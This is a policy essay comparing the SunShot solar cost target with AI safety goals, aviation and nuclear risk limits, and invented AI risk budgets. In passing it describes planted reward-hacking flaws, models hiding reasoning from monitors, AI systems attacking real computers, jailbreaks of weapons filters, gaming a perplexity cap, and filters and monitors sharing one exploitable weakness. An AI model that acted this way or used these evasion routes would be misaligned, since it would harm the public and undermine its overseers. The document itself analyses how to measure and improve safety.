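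| Goal | One measurable total? | Deadline? | Numerical parts that add up to it? | Money assigned by part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunShot, large solar plants (2010) | Yes, $1/W | 2017, later 2020 | Yes, 50, 10 and 40 cents | Yes, but not in proportion to the cuts |
| OpenAI: align AI much smarter than people (2023) | No | Mid-2027 | No | No, one share of computing power for the whole effort |
| Anthropic: detect most problems by looking inside AI models (2025) | No, "most" is undefined | 2027 | No | No |
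| UK research agency ARIA: AI with mathematical safety guarantees | No | Dates for funding rounds | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: find ways around its own safeguards (2026) | Yes, but for one kind of safeguard | January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| OpenAI's leaders: limit how capable AI becomes (2026) | Yes, but it measures capability | No | No | No |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

The AI safety goal most like SunShot's came from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

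Developers already trained AI systems partly by having people judge their answers. OpenAI expected this to stop working once the systems were much smarter than the people judging them. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning more capable systems.

The plan had three steps. The team would first develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, for instance by having AI systems help check others. It would then test the trained model by automatically searching its behavior and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst problems.

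OpenAI named research areas under each step but set no numerical targets for them. It didn't specify, for example, what share of the deliberately misaligned models the tests had to detect. It expected its priorities to change substantially and new research areas to appear. That was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't yet know all the parts of a solution to alignment, whereas DOE knew in 2010 that a solar plant would need modules, inverters and something to mount them on.

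OpenAI also had no measurable total to divide. According to a footnote in its announcement, solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. Because that standard is either met or not, a team can't use it to report being 86% of the way there, as DOE did for home solar systems. The announcement doesn't mention SunShot or any other program that divided a numerical target.

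The only precise-looking number was for resources, with OpenAI promising the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that amount. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

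One of these people told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If running all the hardware the pledge was based on for one year counts as 100 units of computing, 20% a year for four years is 80 units, while 5% a year is 20. The 20% was also a share of OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023. If that power doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the company's total three years later.

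OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The shortfall would have been easier to spot if OpenAI had assigned the computing power to separate research areas, but clearly defining the 20% would have been enough.

### Anthropic's goal for interpretability

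Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. A modern language model consists of billions of numbers that its developers didn't choose individually, so they usually can't say exactly why it gives a particular answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that this had to change before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

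The deadline came from Amodei's estimate of when the tools would be needed. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. DOE had similarly worked backward from the price of competing electricity to the price of a solar plant. But Amodei also bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, which is later than the deadline. The two dates are compatible only if detecting "most model problems" is a good deal easier than making such a diagnosis.

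It's hard to tell, because the goal doesn't define "most", "reliably" or "problems". To say that a tool finds most of a model's problems, researchers need to know how many problems there are, and they can't count the ones they haven't found.

An experiment described in the same essay offers a partial solution. One group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other groups tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If researchers planted 50 different flaws and found 40 with the tools, the detection rate would be 80%. This rate would probably overstate how well the tools work, because flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, but researchers could still track whether it rises or falls.

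Another possible measure in the essay is the share of a model's concepts that researchers have found, but it's less useful. Anthropic had identified over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By those figures, researchers had found at most about 3%. Nobody knows how much safer a model becomes when that share rises from 3% to 30%, and the missing 70% could include the concept that matters.

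Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into understandable components and working out how the components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change was that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers monitor AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning, which works less well when a model can solve a problem without writing out its steps. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than its earlier models. Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved outside experiments, including by attacking real computer systems, and investigators needed to find out why.

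This doesn't mean that Anthropic gave up its 2027 goal. Finding most of a model's problems doesn't require fully understanding it, and the new work on monitoring is arguably closer to the goal than the old work was. But less than a month before 2027 began, Lindsey also wrote that the monitoring tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues described moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems they could work on directly, using experiments to measure progress. Anyone who had divided the target numerically in 2023 or 2024 might therefore have given a large share to a kind of research that both teams later cut back.

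### Government research programs

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) divided a safety program into parts and assigned money to at least one of them. ARIA (2025) described Safeguarded AI as a £59 million program to develop a general method for producing AI systems for particular uses. The method was meant to provide "quantitative safety guarantees". For an electricity network, such a guarantee might be a proven upper limit on the chance that an AI controller causes a blackout.

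ARIA originally split the work into three technical areas:

- Researchers in the first area would build the software for describing a part of the world mathematically, stating what an AI system must and mustn't do there, and checking proofs that it complies.
- The second area was machine learning. Its researchers would use advanced AI to help experts build the mathematical models and to train systems whose behavior could be verified.
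- In the third, teams would try the method on real problems, such as running energy networks or clinical trials.

These areas depend on each other, as a solar module, inverter and rack do. A proof is useful only if the mathematical model behind it is right and someone can check the proof. However, the areas don't add up to a single measure of safety. ARIA budgeted £1 million for teams to develop proposals in the machine learning area and £18 million for a single winner, together about a third of the program's money. This divided the budget, but ARIA had no equivalent of DOE's funding chart to estimate how much safety each third would buy. Guarantees for different uses, such as a power network and a clinical trial, also can't be added together.

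ARIA never made the £18 million award as planned. In an interview published in November, the program's director explained that the team now expected many of the necessary capabilities to "come online soon by default", meaning that AI companies would develop them anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA stopped the selection and, as it later explained, put more effort into the first area and shifted the applications toward cybersecurity. Under ARIA's current plan, the first area aims to develop tools that let large numbers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) produce mathematically verified work.

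DOE, by contrast, kept spending the most on modules, partly to support American manufacturing, even though the world market was setting module prices. ARIA's decision shows another option for a funder when outside progress makes one part of a program less necessary. The decision was probably easier because ARIA hadn't promised that the machine learning area would deliver a fixed share of the result.

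Another British government body, the AI Security Institute, divides the problem by breaking down safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough. In its 2025 research agenda, its alignment team proposed to sketch these arguments. The team might argue, for example, that a system is safe if claims A, B and C are true. Any claim that nobody can yet support becomes a research problem. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15 million, funds outside researchers to work on such problems.

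The three parts of the solar price covered the whole plant by definition, so DOE didn't have to argue that its list was complete. AI safety needs an argument that solving a given list of problems would be enough, and a safety case sketch is a way to make one. But the sketch doesn't show whether one claim deserves twice as much money as another.

### Acceptable risk in company frameworks

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A typical framework defines a threshold in words, such as being able to significantly help a person with little training make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked roughly like this, and none gave a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

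The company xAI did include numerical criteria in its August 2025 framework. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on its tests. This limit is measurable, but it doesn't cap the probability of harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 differently worded requests would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. To turn the criterion into a level of risk, xAI would also have had to estimate how many people would try and how much damage an answer would help them do.

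The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, also leaves it to companies to set the acceptable level of risk. It asks developers to define measurable levels of risk and to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI safety and security. The first was the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks". Without an agreed limit, a company that wanted to divide its risk among several safeguards would have to choose the total acceptable risk itself.

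Companies can set precise goals for individual safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes an example from February 2026. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them, known as jailbreaks. Its goal was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants combined.

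Anthropic planned to judge success with a report comparing the two sets of findings. It stated only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but finished on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. By then it had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of outside tests run between April and September.

Of the AI safety goals discussed here, this one is the most like a SunShot component target. It has a baseline, a test and a date, so Anthropic could tell when it had been met. But it is like a 10-cent target for inverters set without a one-dollar target for the whole system. Getting better at finding jailbreaks should make the filters harder to get around, but the goal doesn't include an estimate of how much this lowers the overall risk from biological weapons, or of how that risk compares with the risk from an AI system acting on its own.

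### A limit on perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure to compare their models and inform common safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

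**perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)**

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one fifth, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The average inside the formula is called the loss, so researchers use "loss" and "perplexity" almost interchangeably.

Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people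 AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The proposal would cap capability, and perplexity does not measure safety. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results, which teaches it to solve problems and write code, and also to be honest and avoid harm. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) pointed out that perplexity as used here depends only on pretraining. Two models could therefore have the same score even if one had learned to be honest and the other to deceive its users.

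Perplexity isn't a complete measure of capability either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Dollars per watt had a similar weakness, since it didn't reflect how sunny a site was. Unlike the weather, though, AI companies would respond to a limit on perplexity.

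Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov was unsure it would, especially if a limit pushed every company to focus on reinforcement learning.

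Anthropic raised that push as one of its objections when it replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he also warned that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica summarized the argument.

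Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave an example of how a company could cheat. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, which is as far from the limit as possible, even if the model is extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick easily, but there are probably subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues also worried that companies would store up better methods during the pause and leap ahead when the limit was relaxed.

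Larsen and colleagues still supported the idea, because even a limit with loopholes would provide more time, and companies could improve it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quoted a researcher who preferred it to counting computing power. Companies are getting much more out of the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would miss a lot of progress.

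Only the proposal's condition for raising the limit concerns safety. OpenAI's leaders want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This could become a constraint quite soon, since OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lindsey. A company could test monitoring by having a model attempt forbidden actions and measuring what share the monitors catch. The companies would then have to agree on how large a share is enough, and that number would be much closer to a safety target than any level of perplexity.

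## What a numerical division of an AI safety target would need

DOE could divide its one-dollar-per-watt target for four reasons. The cost of every part of a solar plant could be stated in the same unit, dollars per watt. These costs added up to the total by definition, since the balance of system included everything except the module and the power electronics. Each part had a measured starting price, although DOE's figures for 2010 didn't always agree. And DOE could tell roughly how low the total had to go from the wholesale price of electricity, which it didn't set.

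AI safety meets these conditions poorly. The obvious unit is the probability of a defined harm per year, but people disagree about which harms to count. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition gives no way to add up smaller harms of different kinds. Probabilities, too, can be added together only in some cases. Unlike the cost of solar power, the current probability of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from invoices, and no market shows what probability is low enough.

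Regulators of airplanes and nuclear reactors had similar difficulties, because the accidents they worry about most are very rare. They still divided numerical safety targets, and their documents show how much they had to assume to do so.

### The aviation limit

Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit applies to each "failure condition", or distinct way the systems can fail, not to the airplane as a whole. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the Concorde.

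In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that the airplane's systems caused 10% of these, and reasoned that the systems of a new airplane should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total meant analyzing every hazard on the airplane together, which they found impractical. So they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

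**(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour**

The total was based on the accident record, but European regulators wrote in their version of the guidance, *AMJ25.1309*, that they had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". An airplane with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the rate of system-caused accidents that the regulators intended. The limit isn't strict in practice either, since the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion.

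The FAA has kept the number because airliners designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that the number is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

The FAA also leaves some important things out of the calculation. It says putting probabilities on errors by pilots and mechanics is infeasible, so it asks specialists to judge whether the crew would notice a warning and have time to act. For systems with too many possible states to test, it accepts "development assurance", a set of strict checks on how engineers specify, build and verify the system. The checks are stricter for systems whose malfunctions could be more serious. A large AI model has far more possible states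 than any autopilot, so an aviation regulator would probably judge much of its safety by such checks rather than by a failure rate.

### The nuclear limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on the risks that people already live with. For the average person living near a reactor, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

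An engineer can't tell from these goals how reliable a cooling system must be, so NRC staff worked backward from them to two events inside the plant. One was core damage, meaning severe damage to the nuclear fuel. The other was a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The next table follows Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), which reworks the staff's arithmetic.

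| Step | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health goal (0.1% of that) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Chance that a person nearby dies in the worst case | 3% | 0.4% |
| Implied limit (goal ÷ chance of dying) | 1 large early release in 60,000 years | 1 damaged core in 2,000 years |
| Adopted limit | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

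The 3% and the 0.4% come from an analysis of a single plant, Surry in Virginia. The staff also assumed that one worst-case accident accounted for all of the risk of prompt deaths, and another for all of the risk of cancer. In the Surry analysis, the first accident contributed about 8% of the prompt-death risk, and the second contributed 0.2% of the cancer risk. The same analysis put the plant's total risk of prompt deaths at about a thirtieth of the goal. The staff made these assumptions and rounded down to be cautious, so the adopted limits are probably stricter than the health goals require.

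The anchor can also change for reasons unrelated to reactors. The risk of accidental death in the United States had risen to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its calculation and counted overdoses, it would allow reactors to cause 36% more prompt deaths.

The regulators called these smaller limits "partitioned" objectives. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk 1990), a memo by the commission's secretary, records that the commissioners supported a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. For one class of new designs, they also accepted a 10% limit on the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged. Multiplying the two limits gives a release limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, but the commissioners' guideline for large releases was ten times stricter, at 1 in a million per year. Part of the gap may come from how a large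 release was defined, since the memo also includes a request that the staff redefine the term.

The commissioners worried that a designer might make core damage so rare that a weaker containment building would be enough, yet still miss the containment target. The memo therefore told the staff to set that target in a way that didn't discourage preventing core damage. With DOE's component targets, too, a design could be good enough overall and still miss one of the targets.

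The commissioners did not make the partitioned objectives requirements because they thought the estimates were too uncertain for licensing and that nobody could quantify how well a plant's staff would run it. NRC (1997) acknowledged that its staff had used the goals without stating how confident it was that a plant met them. In 2024 the commissioners again declined to write the health goals into a rule, this time for advanced reactors, and asked instead for a broader "comprehensive plant risk metric" to use alongside other requirements.

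### From an acceptable risk to a test score

Some AI researchers want companies to take a similar approach. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it might forbid an AI system from raising the probability of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

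They suggested working from the risk threshold down to something a company can test:

1. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which maps the steps between an AI system and the harm.
3. The risk model shows at which capabilities the risk would exceed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. Those capabilities become the thresholds that trigger the safeguards.

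This is much like the nuclear derivation, which has health goals at the top and core damage further down. Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulators' use of risk thresholds to choose safety measures.

Company frameworks tend to contain the lower steps but not the top one. The framework that defines severe harm in deaths and dollars also has "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that may mean a model has reached a dangerous capability. But it gives no probabilities, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 10% on stating its risk tolerance numerically.

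Researchers have begun to develop methods for the middle steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 proposals that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed systematic ways to identify and analyze AI risks, and Campos and colleagues proposed a complete framework for managing them.

A risk model usually multiplies several uncertain numbers, such as how many people will attempt an attack, what share of them an AI system could help, and how often they would then succeed. Multiplying them compounds their uncertainties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has five steps and experts know each to within a factor of 3. If their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power of √5). With a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the actual risk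 could then be anywhere from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 117,000, so the estimate couldn't show whether the company had met a limit of 1 in 2,000. If the experts were too optimistic at every step, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 243.

The acceptable total is just as hard to set. Hardly anyone would accept the NRC's goal for prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million per person per year, if it were applied to everyone in the world. An event that killed everyone would need a yearly probability below 1 in 2 million, but an event that killed one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, could happen every other year. The NRC's goal is tolerable partly because it applies only to the few people who live within a mile of a reactor.

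Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose the number. Whoever chooses it has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. No measurement can settle these questions, whereas DOE could look up the price of wholesale power.

### A risk budget with invented numbers

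Suppose that a government nevertheless limits the probability of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per year, or 0.1%. It divides this risk budget among three causes:

| Cause | Yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons made with an AI system's help | 0.05% |
| Cyberattacks carried out with an AI system's help | 0.03% |
| AI systems acting against their developers' intentions | 0.02% |
| Total | 0.10% |

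Limits for separate causes can be added almost like prices. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.09997%, slightly less than the sum because two could happen in the same year. If the causes are connected, the chance still can't exceed the sum. The government needs to know only that each cause stays within its limit and that the list of causes is complete, not how the causes are connected.

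Dividing the target does require knowing how many companies share the budget. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk of a biological weapon when it releases a system. If that means 0.01 percentage points, five such releases would use up the whole biological limit. The nuclear limits don't account for the number of reactors either, because each limit applies to one reactor. A hundred reactors exactly at the core damage limit would average one damaged core per century.

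Safeguards against the same cause don't add up like this. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone makes an attempt at a biological weapon that would succeed without safeguards. A filter blocks dangerous answers, and a separate monitor looks for suspicious accounts and alerts the company's staff. In tests, each fails against 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the remaining risk is:

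**5% × 10% × 10% = 0.05%**

This is exactly the limit for biological weapons. But suppose that the filter and the monitor rely on the same AI model to recognize dangerous text, and that some attackers disguise their requests in a way that this model misses. Both safeguards then fail together. If *s* is the share of attempts that defeat both through this common weakness, and each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, then:

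**chance that both fail = s + (10% − s)² ÷ (1 − s)**

| Attempts that exploit the common weakness | Both safeguards fail | Biological risk | Total risk, with the other two causes at their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 0.18% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0.50% | 0.55% |

A shared weakness in only 3% of attempts more than doubles the total risk. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal this, because each would still fail 10% of the time. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness wouldn't help much either. A third would lower the chance that all of them fail only from 3.5% to 3.0%, whereas if all the safeguards were independent, a third would lower it from 1% to 0.1%.

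Aviation engineers do the same multiplication. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, and the airplane is lost only if a second part, which fails about once in a million hours, fails as well. The airplane would then be lost about once in a billion hours. But the manufacturer has to show that the failures are independent. If it can't, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's guidance lists common causes to look for, including fires, leaking fluids, lost power, design errors and sensors that feed several systems. The AI model behind both the filter and the monitor is much like a sensor that feeds several systems. By the FAA's rule, the two safeguards would count as one that fails 10% of the time, and the company would be far over its budget.

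The company could test the safeguards together. In 1,000 simulated attempts, independent safeguards should both fail about 10 times, while safeguards with the 3% weakness should both fail about 35 times. That difference is easy to see, as long as testers try the disguises real attackers would use.

### Objections to the numbers

Airplane parts fail by accident, whereas attackers look for weaknesses to exploit. In the example, the common weakness affects 3% of attempts because only some attackers know about it. If one of them publishes it, everyone can use it, and the biological risk rises to 5%, fifty times the entire budget. The number of attempts might rise as well. The nuclear regulators haven't solved this problem. *NUREG-1860*, a 2007 NRC study of how to license future reactors, describes the risk from theft, sabotage and attack as very difficult to estimate. Its answer is "defense in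 depth", the use of several successive protections so that safety doesn't depend on any one estimate being right. This is good advice for AI too, but the example shows that it works only if the protections don't share a weakness.

A government could decide how much total risk from AI is acceptable before any AI catastrophe has happened. British regulators started from the rate of airplane crashes, but the NRC started from car accidents, cancer and other ordinary risks. Estimating whether a given AI system meets the limit would be harder. Engineers have decades of experience with light-water reactors, the ordinary type, yet the NRC found methods for estimating the risk from fires less mature than those for failures inside the plant.

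AI systems also change quickly. The limits on core damage and large releases are valid only for existing light-water reactors, because they depend on the reactor's size, its fuel's behavior and evacuation plans. The Surry calculation assumed a reactor producing 2,441 megawatts of heat, and a microreactor might produce 5. AI companies release new models far more often than anyone invents a new kind of reactor, so analysts would have to keep recalculating the lower-level limits. Koessler and colleagues see this as an argument for risk thresholds, because a limit on risk can stay the same as models and safeguards change, while a rule that requires a particular safeguard may lock in a method that soon becomes outdated. The NRC similarly kept its health goals for new reactor types while looking for different ways to meet them.

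I think unknown causes are the most serious obstacle.

The sum of the limits doesn't cap the total risk if the list of causes is incomplete, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. DOE could find the cost of everything else by subtracting the cost of the known parts from the price of the whole plant, but nobody knows the total risk from AI, so the risk from unlisted causes can't be calculated that way. A government could reserve part of its risk budget for causes no one has thought of, but it couldn't check whether that part was large enough.

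Companies might also produce estimates that are too low, since a low estimate lets them release a model. Koessler and colleagues list this among the arguments against risk thresholds, but they also argue that a limit set in advance prevents a company from talking itself into accepting more risk once a model is ready. If the limit is fixed, it is easier for a company to understate the risk than to loosen the limit, so someone outside the company would have to check the estimate.

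The main reply to these objections is that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes down a number. Writing one down lets others disagree with it and helps the company spend its safety budget consistently. Rough numbers can be enough to guide that spending. If one cause appears a thousand times more likely than another, a twelvefold error doesn't change which deserves attention first.

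Still, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, using risk thresholds to help set them. They recommended giving risk estimates more weight if the estimates become more reliable. The NRC's commissioners made a similar decision in 1990, with much better data.

### Dividing the cost of safety instead

Some quantities in AI safety are more like a price, because developers can measure them on ordinary traffic without waiting for a catastrophe. These include the computing power a safeguard uses, the delay it adds to answers and how often it blocks harmless requests.

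Suppose a company decides that its safeguards may block at most 1% of harmless requests, and allots 0.5% to a filter for biology, 0.3% to one for cyberattacks and 0.2% to one for fraud. The total can't exceed 1%, and it is lower if the filters make the same mistakes, because a request that two filters block counts only once. Multiplying failure rates, by contrast, doesn't work when safeguards share a weakness. The company can also measure each filter's starting rate, and it can base the overall limit loosely on how many wrongly blocked requests customers will tolerate before they switch to a competitor.

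Each cost target also needs a minimum level of protection, such as stopping 95% of a fixed set of test attacks, because otherwise a filter that never blocks anything would meet it. Similarly, the price of a solar module means little without its efficiency and lifetime. The test set would need regular updates as attackers learn, and a filter might then miss a target that it had met the year before.

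With such a minimum, the goal would resemble SunShot's more closely than a risk budget does. DOE tried to make solar power cheap enough that people would choose it, rather than assigning each component a share of the country's carbon emissions. Cheaper safeguards could likewise spread to companies that now consider them too expensive, although nobody could calculate from the price alone how much safer the world would become.

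According to Chilk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost, and weighs costs against benefits only for improvements beyond that level. An AI developer that divided a cost budget without setting a similar minimum level of protection could end up treating the budget as the most it would ever spend on safety.

Cost targets can also discourage independence. The cheapest way to run a filter and a monitor is to have both use the same AI model, which saves computing power and helps each meet its cost target. But sharing a model also gives them the common weakness that more than doubled the risk in the example.
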